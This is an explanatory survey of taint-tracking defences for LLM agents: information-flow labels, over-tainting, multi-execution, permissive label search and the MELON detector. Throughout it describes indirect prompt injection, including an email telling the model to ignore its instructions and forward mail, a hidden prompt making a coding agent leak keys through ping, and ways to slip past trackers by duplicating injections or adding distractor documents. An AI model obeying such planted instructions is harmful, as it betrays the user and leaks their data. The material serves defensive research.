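# Multi-execution and variable-based taint tracking for LLM agents: runtime overhead, over-tainting and deterministic guarantees

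## What labels do in an LLM agent and why they spread too far

Taint tracking is a computer security technique in which a system labels each piece of data, copies the label onto everything it derives from that data, and checks the labels before it does anything with consequences. Earlier trackers worked on ordinary programs, for example to catch phone apps that leak private data. Researchers now apply the technique to LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions on a user's behalf. The appeal is that ordinary code does the check, so if the labels and the rule are right, the check holds whatever the model outputs. Security researchers call this a deterministic guarantee.

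A language model mixes everything in its input, so labels spread to outputs that the labelled data never affected. Multi-execution and variable-based tracking both limit this spread. Multi-execution runs the model more than once to find out which inputs affected the output. Variable-based tracking gives the decision-making model only a name for the labelled data, not the data itself.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

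Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise her three newest emails and send the summary to her colleague Ben. The code that runs the agent passes her request to the model, along with a system message from the developer and a description of the available tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that reads a mailbox. The model outputs either a reply to Ana or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. Here it requests `read_emails(number=3)`. The code runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then writes the summary and requests `send_message(to="Ben", message=...)` with the summary as the message. The cycle ends when the model outputs a reply instead of a tool call.

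In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call the part of the loop that picks the next step the planner. Their simplest version, the basic planner, appends every message to the history and passes on whatever call the model requests. The surrounding code decides whether to execute the call, so that code can apply a rule before anything runs. The model receives the entire history each time, so an email read at the first step is still part of its input at the tenth.

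Attackers exploit that second property. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve, and showed it working against Bing's GPT-4 chat. One of Ana's emails might contain a line ordering the model to ignore its instructions and forward her newest message to a stranger. The model receives Ana's request and the attacker's line as one stream of tokens, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines eleven real attacks on agents. In one, a prompt hidden in a code file led the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and leak them through `ping`, a network command that the agent could run without asking its user.

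Developers have trained models to resist such instructions and have put filters in front of the models. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed, but Costa and colleagues object that they don't give the firm assurance a bank or a hospital may need. A label check depends only on where the data came from, not on recognising an attack.

### Labels and the join

A label in these systems usually has two halves. The integrity half marks data as trusted (T), or as untrusted (U) if an attacker could have written it. The confidentiality half records who may read the data, which in the simplest scheme is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) credits the computer scientist Kenneth Biba with observing that the two halves mirror each other, because confidentiality restricts where information may go and integrity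 restricts where it may come from.

Labels are ordered from less to more restrictive. Public comes below secret for confidentiality, and trusted comes below untrusted for integrity, because a system may do fewer things with untrusted data. Pairing a confidentiality level with an integrity level gives four possible labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | trusted, public | the user's request |
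| (T, H) | trusted, secret | a record from a company database |
| (U, L) | untrusted, public | a web page |
| (U, H) | untrusted, secret | a private email from an outsider |

The first row is the bottom of the order and the last row is the top. The two middle rows are not comparable because each is stricter than the other in one respect. This kind of order is called a lattice, and the join of several labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that covers them all. If an agent merges the database record with the web page, the result gets the label (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H). It is secret because of the record and untrusted because of the page, although neither source was both secret and untrusted.

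Costa and colleagues also use a finer confidentiality half, which lists the people permitted to read the data. The join then becomes set intersection, because only someone who may read both sources may read a text made out of both. Say Ana's first email went to Ana, Ben and Carla, and her second to Ana, Ben and Dev. A summary of the two gets

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Dev} = {Ana, Ben}.

Adding another source can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Integrity can be tracked in a similar way with sets of possible writers. There the join is the union, because anyone who could have written to either source may have influenced the combined data.

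Labels take effect only through a policy, a rule that allows or blocks a tool call based on the labels of the call and its arguments. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Their integrity policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Their confidentiality policy allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone at the receiving end is permitted to read it.

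### Why a model call defeats ordinary taint tracking

Taint tracking is easy in a conventional program because instructions specify the values they use. When the program executes `total = price + tax`, the tracker joins the labels of `price` and `tax`, puts the result on `total`, and ignores all other variables in memory. For a call to a library function, it relies on a dataflow summary, which describes which inputs the function passes on to its output.

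A model call comes with no such summary. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the transformation happens inside the model and not in source code, so an analyst without further information must assume either that every input reached the output or that none did. Assuming that none did is useless for security, because an attacker's command would come out of the model with a clean label. *GIF* (DAPLab, Columbia University, 2026) gives the technical reason for assuming that every input did: in a model that writes one token at a time, any input token can influence any output token. The tracker that Costa and colleagues attach to their loop therefore labels each model response with the join of the labels on everything in the conversation, including tool descriptions. This conservative propagation is safe because the label can never be too lenient,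 provided that the input labels were right.

Tainting everything produces many false alarms. Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 pairs of a prompt input and a model output from real Python applications, and had three models classify what became of each input. In 7.0% of the pairs, the input left no visible trace in the output. They then took 353 cases in which a program passes model output towards a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database. Human reviewers judged that attacker-controlled content could get through in 110 of them. The rule that taints everything flags all 353 cases, so it catches all 110, but only 31.2% of its alarms are correct.

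Given the gap between those two results, inputs that the model ignores are too rare to explain most of the false alarms. More often, either the input affects the output in a reduced form, as when a long product review becomes a score of 4, or the surrounding program never carries the attacker's content to the dangerous operation. A yes-or-no label cannot distinguish a copied paragraph from a single digit. An input can also influence the output without leaving a visible trace. In one kind of error that Xu and colleagues report, the classifiers marked a system prompt as ignored although it had shaped the style of the answer.

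### The email example, label by label

Ana's request shows how the conservative rule works in a run. It closely resembles a task that Costa and colleagues analyse, in which the summary is sent as a Slack message. In this example, her third email went to Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, and all three emails are harmless.

1. The context starts with the system message and Ana's request. Both are trusted, and neither contains anything secret, so the context has the label (T, everyone).
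2. The model requests `read_emails(number=3)`. The request inherits the trusted label of the context, and the policy allows it.
3. The tool returns the emails. Strangers can write to Ana's inbox, so the tracker marks all three bodies untrusted. It intersects the three lists of readers and gets {Ana, Ben}.
4. The loop appends the emails to the conversation. The label of the context becomes (T, everyone) ⊔ (U, {Ana, Ben}) = (U, {Ana, Ben}).
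5. The model writes an accurate summary and requests `send_message` with Ben as the recipient. The tracker cannot tell which tokens the model drew on for which part of its output, so the choice of tool, the recipient and the text all get the label of the context.
6. The policy looks at the labels. Ben is a permitted reader, so confidentiality is no obstacle. But the call sends something out, which makes it consequential, and its label is untrusted. The policy blocks it.

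Nobody attacked Ana in this run. Her request named both the action and the recipient, and only the text of the summary depended on the emails. Accurate labels would have been T for the choice of tool, T for Ben's name and U for the text. Over-tainting means giving an output a more restrictive label than its actual dependence on the inputs warrants. In this run, both the tool choice and the recipient were over-tainted.

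However, every label up to the call would have been the same if the second email had carried an injection and the model had obeyed it by picking a different recipient. A rule that uses only the labels therefore can't stop the hijacked run without also stopping the honest one. Telling them apart requires either more information about what the model did or a change to what the model sees.

Confidentiality labels fail in the same way. If the third email had gone only to Ana, the set of permitted readers would have shrunk to {Ana}, and the agent could not have sent Ben the summary even if the summary left that email out.

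Over-tainting builds up as the conversation goes on, a problem called label creep. Suppose Ana gives up on the summary and asks the same agent to put a dentist's appointment in her calendar. The request is hers and has nothing to do with the emails, but they are still in the context, so the new call is also labelled untrusted and the policy blocks it.

The term "label creep" is much older than LLM agents. Sabelfeld and Myers used it for systems that compute labels while a program runs. After such a program branches on a secret, the label of the whole process has to stay high, because the choice of branch reveals something about the secret. They concluded that label creep made these systems too restrictive to be generally useful. A compiler can reduce the problem by examining both branches in advance and finding the line after them that runs whatever the secret was. It can safely lower the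 label from that line on, but a model's decisions have no visible point where the branches rejoin.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use a small model to describe how labels spread in agents. When an agent receives data with a more restrictive label than its own, through a tool result or a message from another agent, it takes the join of the two labels as its new label. The modelled agents are stateful, to reflect the persistent memory of real ones, so the label carries over from one step to the next. Under these rules, the label can rise but never fall. Lowering it requires a deliberate exception, called declassification for confidentiality labels and endorsement for integrity labels, and someone has to decide when that is safe.

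### Explicit flows, implicit flows and noninterference

Over-tainting would be easier to avoid if data could influence an action only by turning up in it. A standard pair of examples, which *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* takes from earlier work by Dorothy Denning, shows why it is harder than that. The assignment `leak = secret` copies a secret into a public variable. This is an explicit flow. Now consider

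```
if ((secret % 2) == 0)
    leak = 0;
else
    leak = 1;
```

`leak` ends up holding the last bit of the secret, even though no line copies the secret. This is an implicit flow, which passes information through the choice of which code runs.

LLM agents have both explicit and implicit flows. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) calls a flow explicit if fragments of the source appear in the result, possibly reworded, and implicit if the source controls the decision to produce the result but its content does not appear there. In the paper's explicit example, a web page contains a hidden instruction to work a confidential patient note into a research memo in polished language. The agent complies, and no phrase of the note appears word for word in the memo. In the implicit example, an agent normally passes its search results to a tool that runs code. A poisoned search result contains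 an instruction to send all results to an outside address first, and the agent calls a tool that sends them there.

An analyst can find the `if` where a program branches, but a model branches inside its weights, and the log of the run records only the resulting call. A tracker that matches copied text therefore misses the redirected call. Joining the labels over the whole context covers it, because every call after the search carries the search result's untrusted label. Harmless calls after a search carry that label too, which is the same over-tainting as in Ana's example. Cai and colleagues make this complaint about rules based only on the path from one tool to another.

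Noninterference is the strictest requirement that covers both kinds of flow. It requires that protected inputs make no difference to what an observer sees. For confidentiality, this means that two runs differing only in the secret data must look the same to an outsider, and for integrity, that two runs differing only in the untrusted data must lead the agent to take the same actions. An agent that summarises emails cannot fully meet this requirement, since the summary is supposed to depend on the emails. But Ana could reasonably demand that the choice of tool and the recipient stay the same whatever her correspondents write. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for agents and prove a weaker confidentiality property that covers only explicit flows.

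### Three kinds of tracker and a shared benchmark

The definition of noninterference compares two runs, and some researchers have taken that literally. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, sort the existing trackers for agents by mechanism:

- Multi-execution trackers run the model several times, with and without an input, and measure how much the output changes.
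- Variable-based trackers replace data with variables, which reduces over-tainting and keeps the guarantee deterministic; FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, is one of these.
- Model-based trackers give a language model the record of a run and ask it to work out where the information went.

Model-based tracking relies on a second model to assess information flow, and an attacker can try to fool that model too. Multi-execution and variable-based tracking do not depend on a model's assessment, but Kim and colleagues warn that both add substantial running time, which limits their use where users expect a quick answer. They also list label creep as a risk for the whole class of methods.

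Researchers compare many of these defences on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark built by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack messaging account, a bank and a travel agency. Each has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and a set of injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. The benchmark hides the attacker's text where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which gave 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases. The benchmark has since grown. Costa and colleagues worked with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks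 in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations.

Ordinary code checks the state of the simulated environment after the run to determine whether a task succeeded, for example whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an effective injection might hijack the judge too. They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing any of the attacker's work. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

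AgentDojo's data has no taint labels, so anyone who tests a tracker on it has to add them. Costa and colleagues marked a field untrusted if at least one injection task targets it, which makes every email body untrusted, whoever sent it. They also wrote the policies. Another team could choose different labels and policies and get different utility figures from the same tracker. The benchmark's automatic checks also make mistakes. Costa and colleagues manually reviewed the attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful and found that the policy had blocked the tool call in some of them.

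Even so, the benchmark shows that Ana's blocked message is a realistic example. With GPT-4o and no attacker, the basic planner of Costa and colleagues completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without policy checks on its labels and 20.0% with them.

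## Re-running the model to find which inputs mattered

A label on the whole context doesn't show what the model would have done without Ana's emails. One way to find out is to run the model again without them. Before LLM agents existed, security researchers were already running ordinary programs several times, a technique called secure multi-execution, and they proved theorems about it. Those theorems apply to language models only if the system releases the second run's output. Many methods for LLMs instead compare the two outputs and release the original one, which gives an estimate but no guarantee.

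### Secure multi-execution

Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens introduced secure multi-execution in 2010 to stop a program from leaking secrets without having to analyse its code. The system runs the program once for each security level, gives each run only the inputs that an observer at that level may see, and keeps only the run's outputs at that level. With two levels, public (L) and secret (H), the public run gets only the public input and supplies the public output, while the secret run gets all the input but supplies only the secret output.

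Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, express this as a formula. They treat a program p as a function that takes a set x of labelled items and returns another such set. The projection x↓ℓ contains the items of x with a label at or below ℓ, and the selection x@ℓ contains the items labelled exactly ℓ. Multi-execution turns p into the program

ME[p](x) = ⋃ { p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ | ℓ ∈ 𝓛 },

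where 𝓛 is the set of all labels. For every label ℓ, the system hides whatever ℓ may not see, runs p on the rest, keeps the outputs labelled ℓ, and finally merges what it kept.

The example program `leakBit` outputs a public 1 if its input contains a secret 1, and a public 0 otherwise. Without multi-execution, it leaks the secret. Under multi-execution, the secret run can still output a public 1, but the system keeps only secret outputs from that run and discards the 1. The public run receives an empty input and outputs a public 0, so the only public output is 0 whatever the secret is.

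In general, if two inputs x and y differ only in their secret items, hiding those items leaves the same set, so x↓L = y↓L. The public outputs are p(x↓L)@L and p(y↓L)@L, which are equal because p receives the same input both times. This holds whatever p does, even if the program is badly written or malicious.

Multi-execution is also transparent, meaning it doesn't change programs that were already secure. If p is noninterfering, then ME[p](x) = p(x). The secret output stays the same because the secret run has the full input, and so does the public output, since in a noninterfering program it doesn't depend on the secrets. The join over the whole context isn't transparent, which is why it blocked Ana's dentist appointment.

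Neither result covers whether a program finishes. A program that loops forever unless it finds a certain secret will never finish under multi-execution, because the public run never finds the secret. A single model call normally stops at a token limit, but an agent loop may not finish, because the model may keep requesting `read_emails` when the emails are missing from its context.

### How the number of runs grows

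With finer labels than public and secret, the system needs a run for every distinct combination of labels that can occur. Algehed and Flanagan (2021), in *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow*, count the runs with a closure set. If S is the set of labels on the input, then

C(S) = { ⊔S′ | S′ ⊆ S }

contains the join of every subset of S, including the empty subset, whose join is the bottom label. The number of runs is the size of C(S).

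Suppose n people each have their own label. If any mixture of two people's data gets the top label, there are at most n + 2 runs. If the system instead distinguishes every possible group of people, there can be up to 2ⁿ runs. The maximum for three people is five runs in the first case and eight in the second, and for twenty people it is 22 and 1,048,576.

Ana's inbox falls in between. Her three emails have the reader lists {Ana, Ben, Carla}, {Ana, Ben, Dev} and {Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev}, and her request has the label "everyone". Joining these labels produces only one new list, {Ana, Ben}. The closure has five members, so multi-execution would run the model five times for one step of the agent.

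A better design can't avoid this growth in general. Algehed and Flanagan proved in a 2020 paper that any secure and transparent method that treats the program as a black box takes time exponential in the number of principals, the parties whose data it keeps apart. They also proved that every transparent method, including those that look inside the program, is equivalent to multi-execution up to a polynomial factor in running time. Coarser labels reduce the number of runs, but they also cause over-tainting, because a text that draws on two people's data gets the top label even if both of them could read it.

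### Releasing a second run or comparing two

A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so noninterference has to require the same probability distribution over public outputs rather than the same public output. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a theorem of this kind for a small programming language in which developers can write agents. The argument for multi-execution still holds under this definition, because a secret can't affect the output probabilities of a run that never receives it.

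Transparency helps much less because it applies only to programs that were already noninterfering, and Ana's email agent is not one of them. If the system released only the output of a run without the emails, the guarantee would hold, but Ana would get no summary.

Researchers have therefore often compared the second run with the first. In a leave-one-out test, the system removes one input and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses these scores to decide when to switch on a defence against prompt injection. A successful injection has to override the user's request, and the scores are meant to show when this happens. MELON, another defence, compares the tool calls of the original run with those of a masked re-run.

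A leave-one-out test supports a much weaker conclusion than noninterference. Noninterference covers every value the protected input could take, but the test only compares the model's output with and without the actual input. For example, if an email says a meeting is on Friday and the model would have guessed Friday anyway, removing the email doesn't change the answer, even though an email that said Thursday would have changed it.

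In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found cases like this when they replaced one input to a model with other values. In 84 cases, the first replacement left the output unchanged but another changed it, so the input did affect the output. A leave-one-out test detected the effect in only 46.4% of these cases. A system could report a degree of influence instead of a yes or no, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes soft labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. Someone still has to decide how much influence is acceptable, and the measurement can be wrong.

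The harm from a wrong measurement depends on which output the system releases. If it removes the untrusted label and releases the original output, which the model wrote with the untrusted email in its context, any mistake in the comparison marks tainted text as trusted. If it instead releases the output of the run without the email, a mistake can make the answer worse, but the email still can't influence it.

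### A search for a more permissive label

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) combines both uses of a second run. The system uses a comparison to select a smaller set of inputs, then generates the answer again from that set alone. In one example, the question is about the population of New York City. A web search returns a trusted result of approximately 8.4 million and an untrusted one of around 8 million, and the model answers "approximately 8.4 million". The join of the two labels is untrusted, although the trusted result was enough for the answer.

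In their notation, x is the prompt, C the set of retrieved documents and y the model's answer. For a label L′ more permissive than the label of the full context, C|L′ is the set of documents labelled at or below L′. The label L′ passes the test if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ,

where U measures how well the context supports the answer and λ is the tolerance. Siddiqui and colleagues set U to the negative perplexity. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the answer. Say this mean is 0.8 with all the documents, for a perplexity of 1.25. If removing the untrusted documents lowers it to 0.7, the perplexity rises to 1.43. The difference is 0.18, so the label passes with λ = 0.2, the value they used in their agent experiment. If the mean falls to 0.5, the perplexity rises to 2 and the label fails.

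The test feeds the original answer back to the model with fewer documents and reads off the probabilities instead of generating a second answer, so two random samples never have to match word for word.

Testing every subset of n documents would take 2ⁿ tests, so the search tries labels instead. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, it has one candidate to test, the context without any untrusted documents. With more labels, it starts from the label of the full context and tests the next more permissive ones. When a label fails, the search skips every label more permissive than it. The search can return several labels, because two may pass without either being more permissive than the other.

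This shortcut finds every minimal label if adding documents never makes the answer less likely. Real models break that assumption because irrelevant text can distract them, so the search may miss a label that would have worked. The number of candidates is also still exponential if every document has its own label.

The complete procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and all the documents to get the answer y.
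2. Search for more permissive labels under which y remains likely enough.
3. Choose one of them, L′, and run the model again on the prompt and C|L′ to get a new answer y′.
4. Return y′ with the label L′, and discard y.

If the system knows in advance where the answer will go, it can skip the search and retrieve only documents with suitable labels, as the public run of secure multi-execution does. The search is useful when the destination is not yet known, for example when someone may later forward the answer to other people. Costa and colleagues note that their planner could use this search instead of the join over the whole context, but they left it out for simplicity.

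Siddiqui and colleagues also built a version that keeps the documents out of the prompt, using a k-nearest-neighbour language model. This system stores the model's internal representation of the text at each position in the documents, together with the token that came next. When it writes an answer, it looks up the stored positions most similar to the current text and builds a distribution p_kNN from the tokens that followed them. It mixes this with the model's own prediction:

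p(y | x, C) = γ · p_kNN(y | x, C) + (1 − γ) · p_LM(y | x).

To test a smaller set of documents, the system removes the entries of the excluded documents from the lookup. The model's own part of the formula doesn't depend on the documents, so the whole search needs only one additional model call.

### How well the search worked

Siddiqui and colleagues compared both versions with an introspection baseline, in which they asked the model which documents had influenced the answer. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and made three datasets.

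The first dataset contains 128 documents with invented social security numbers and dates of birth, and 64 questions about them. Every document has its own label, and each question comes with 14 documents, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible labels. Some facts appear in more than one place. In one example, documents A, B and C together answer the question, and so do A and D, so a correct search has to return both combinations.

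The second dataset pairs 240 trustworthy news articles with untrustworthy ones on similar topics. Of its 3,465 questions, 647 can be answered without the untrusted article, so their answers could get a better label. For the third, the researchers wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant searches the web, an email account or a calendar. The untrusted result was necessary in half of them.

| Dataset and measure | Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
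|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records: exactly the right set of labels | search, documents in prompt | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| | search, nearest neighbours | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| | introspection | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| News: improvable labels improved | search, documents in prompt | 56.7% | 39.3% |
| Agent conversations: improvable labels improved | search, documents in prompt | 85% | 95% |
| | introspection | 45% | 80% |

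According to the abstract, the method assigned a more permissive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases in the agent setting. The baseline is the join of all the labels, and the cases are the 20 conversations in which a better label was possible. The search improved the label in 17 of them with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 runs from about 62% to 97%. With the larger model, the search beat introspection by only three conversations.

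For the news articles, the paper's claim of improvement in at least half of cases holds only for the smaller model. With that model, 22.7% of the search's improvements left out a document that the answer needed. The figures for records and news are also favourable because the researchers gave the search the dataset's correct answer rather than one the model had written.

The experiments on agent conversations tested answers from the model itself, scoring each by its overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. When the untrusted result was dispensable, which is the case regeneration is meant for, regenerating the answer without it changed the score by less than 0.03. When the result was necessary, leaving it out lowered the score by more than 0.3. The experiments measured whether an answer needed a document, but did not test the search against an attacker who knows about it.

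### What the choice of label can reveal

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that errors in the search can't make the final label unsafe. The model writes y′ only from documents labelled at or below L′, so no other document can put anything into y′. This is correct for the wording of the answer, even if a removed document contained a prompt injection, as long as the input labels were right. Earlier model outputs in the context also need correct labels, because they may repeat untrusted text.

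But the system chooses L′ after reading all the documents, and the choice can carry information. Suppose a public web page says a product will launch in May, and a secret memo either confirms this or says July. Someone asks the agent for the launch date in a public channel. If the memo confirms May, the original answer is "May". The web page alone supports that answer, so the search finds a public label and the agent posts it. If the memo says July, the original answer is "July", which the web page doesn't support, so the label stays secret and the policy blocks the post.

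Every word that the agent posts comes from the web page, but an outsider who sees no post can infer that the memo contradicts the page. This is an implicit flow through the decision to release the answer. With two labels, it reveals at most one bit per question, but an attacker who can edit a public page could learn more by repeating the question. They could write "July" on the page, ask again and see whether an answer arrives, then try other dates.

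A program in Algehed and Flanagan's 2020 paper has the same flaw in its simplest form. It counts its inputs and labels the count with the join of their labels. With no inputs, it outputs a public 0. With one secret input, it outputs a secret 1, which a public observer can't see. The label covers everything that went into the count, but the program still isn't noninterfering, because the label itself depends on the secret. Ordinary taint tracking has the same weakness whenever the presence of a secret document in the context is itself secret.

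When labels track integrity, an attacker can't write any part of a trusted answer but can influence whether the system produces one. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could add distracting documents until no better label passes the test. If several labels pass, untrusted text may also affect which one the system picks, and therefore which trusted documents the new answer relies on.

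The system can avoid the leak by fixing the label according to the answer's destination before it reads anything, but it then loses the flexibility that the search was meant to provide. If it keeps the search, it can guarantee only that no excluded document contributed content to the answer. This guarantee covers explicit flows and is weaker than noninterference.

### Two copies of the same fact

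Say Ana asks the agent when a meeting is, and her first two emails both mention that it has moved to three o'clock. If the system removes either email, the model still finds the time in the other. The answer doesn't change, so a leave-one-out test marks neither email as having mattered. A tracker that relied on this result would drop both emails' labels and let the agent tell anyone the meeting time.

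*Sightline*, by Xu and colleagues, proves this in general. If content appears in two or more interchangeable copies, removing just one has no effect on the output. If the output depends on that content, a removal changes it if and only if every copy is removed. The paper notes that philosophers and lawyers know the same problem from the but-for test of causation, which fails when either of two causes would have been enough.

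They also measured the effect on four language models. They put a value in a prompt, added up to two more copies of it and one unrelated passage, and checked whether the leave-one-out score ranked the original value above the unrelated passage. They report the probability of a correct ranking, where 50% is chance. Leave-one-out scored between 92.9% and 96.6% without extra copies and between 54.0% and 68.8% with two. ContextCite, which removes several passages at random and fits a linear model to the results, did better but still fell to between 64.9% and 90.4%.

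An attacker can exploit this by sending the same injection in two emails. If the system runs leave-one-out tests and then keeps the original output, it could label the hijacked tool call as trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues' search handles duplicates much better because it removes all the documents above a label together. Both copies of the injection are untrusted, so the same test removes both. For Ana's question about the meeting, the context fails if both emails are removed but passes if either one remains. The search therefore returns two labels, {Ana, Ben, Carla} and {Ana, Ben, Dev}. The system can regenerate the answer from the first email and show it to Carla, or from the second and show it to Dev.

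Duplicates can also be useful. If a university's IT department repeats advice previously found only on an untrusted website, the search can find that the trusted copy is sufficient. Siddiqui and colleagues see this as a natural way for a trusted source to endorse information.

Inputs that mattered but whose removal has almost no effect also limit how much over-tainting a leave-one-out test can safely remove. To catch nearly all the inputs that mattered, a system has to set its threshold so low that most irrelevant inputs exceed it too. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that the test missed about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it removed only 13% to 19% of the unnecessary labels. For tool calls in AgentDojo, with a target of 5% missed, it removed at most 15.7%.

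### Runs that disagree by chance

A comparison also goes wrong if the model changes its answer for no relevant reason. Suppose that a model, given exactly the same input twice, disagrees with itself 5% of the time. A system that tests 20 emails by removing each in turn makes 20 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

even if none of the emails mattered. The errors may well be correlated. If the model is torn between two tools, all 20 comparisons could be unreliable at once, while on an easy decision none of them would be.

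A false alarm leaves an unnecessary label in place, which adds to over-tainting. The system can reduce false alarms by running each comparison three times and taking the majority result. Under the same assumptions, this lowers the chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 emails to about 14%.

Some of this noise comes from sampling, since models usually pick each token at random from a distribution. A developer can turn sampling off or reuse random numbers, but two runs on the same input may still differ. Model servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's arithmetic. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the tokens that follow.

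Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, measured how often batching changed a decision in one system. They submitted each of 852 prompts twice to the model Qwen3-4B on the serving software vLLM, which kept regrouping the requests as some finished and others arrived. Safety policies used the model's internal activations to release or refuse each response. With the default settings, the two copies of a prompt received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. In a batch-invariant mode, which removes the effect of the other requests, all 5,964 pairs agreed, so random sampling can't explain the disagreements.

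These were decisions to release or refuse a response. Many agents make less finely balanced choices, so the error rate for tool calls could be quite different. If it were in this range, 20 independent comparisons of tool calls would have a 15% to 73% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Batch-invariant mode would prevent these errors, but Zhang and colleagues note that it slows the server, and vLLM did not support it for Gemma-3-4B, the other model they tested.

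Siddiqui and colleagues' test is less exposed to this noise because it scores a fixed answer, and rounding matters only when the score is close to the threshold. Releasing the output of a second run doesn't require the two runs to agree. But the proof for secure multi-execution assumes that a run depends only on its own input. If a server batches the public and secret runs together, the secret run could in principle alter the rounding in the public one. To meet the assumption exactly, the operator has to use batch-invariant mode or keep the two runs in separate batches.

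## Re-running the model to detect hijacked tool calls

A leave-one-out test removes documents and keeps the user's request, whereas *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the request and keeps the tool results. It then checks whether the model still makes the same tool call. If the model tries to message a stranger even when it can't see what Ana asked for, her emails probably prompted the call.

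MELON doesn't use labels and lets the original run's calls go ahead unless it raises an alarm, so it is a detector and gives no deterministic guarantee. But an agent can still act after reading untrusted emails, because MELON blocks only calls that the emails alone would have produced. MELON covers only integrity, so it doesn't check whether Ben is permitted to read what Ana sends him.

### How the masked re-run works

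Write T for the user's task, A for the model's earlier actions and O for the tool results so far. Zhu and colleagues start from the probability of the model's next action a. After a successful injection,

P(a | T, A, O) ≈ P(a | O),

because the attacker's instruction in O determines what the model does. In a harmless run, P(a | T, A, O) is much larger than P(a | O), since the model would rarely choose that action without the request.

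The simplest test would be to delete T and A, run the model on O, and compare the two outputs at each step. Zhu and colleagues found that this test fails in several ways and added a fix for each.

A model that sees only a series of tool results tends to continue the pattern and invent more calls. An invented call may differ from the one the attacker wanted, so MELON would miss the attack, or it may happen to match what the user asked for and cause a false alarm. MELON therefore gives the model a neutral replacement task that normally needs no tools, which is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. The task includes carrying out instructions so that the masked re-run follows any injection in the data and exposes the call it leads to.

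MELON also removes the earlier actions and presents all the tool results as the contents of a single file, so the model has no sequence of calls to imitate. Two worked examples precede the file. In the first, an inbox contains only a remark about a hobby, and the model summarises it without calling a tool. In the second, a file asks for a weather report and already includes the weather data, so the model creates the report without fetching the data again.

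The two runs may also make the same call at different steps. The original run may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's, while the masked re-run has only the attacker's task and starts it immediately. Comparing the two runs at the same step would miss the match, so MELON caches every call from the masked re-runs and compares each new call in the original run with the whole cache.

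Two hijacked runs may also explain themselves differently or word an email differently. MELON ignores the model's explanations and compares only tool calls. It writes each call as a short text and uses an embedding model φ, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. For a call c in the original run and a cached call h, the similarity is

sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|),

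and MELON raises an alarm if sim(c, h) > θ, with θ = 0.8. For `send_email` it compares only the recipients, and for `send_money` the recipient and the amount. For all other tools, it compares every argument.

When MELON raises an alarm, it stops the whole run before the call executes. A tool call in the masked re-run alone does not trigger an alarm, because many injections fail. If the original run ignores the attacker and continues the user's task, MELON does not stop it.

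### Ana's request with and without an injection

Suppose Ana's second email tells the model to forward her newest message to a stranger. Assume MELON compares `send_message` by recipient only, as it does for `send_email`.

1. The model requests `read_emails(number=3)`. It has read no untrusted data yet, so the cache is empty and the call goes ahead.
2. The emails arrive. The masked re-run receives the neutral task and the text of the emails, follows the attacker's instruction and requests a message to the stranger. MELON stores this call in the cache.
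3. The original run has Ana's request in its context but obeys the attacker too, and also requests a message to the stranger. The two calls match, and MELON stops the run.

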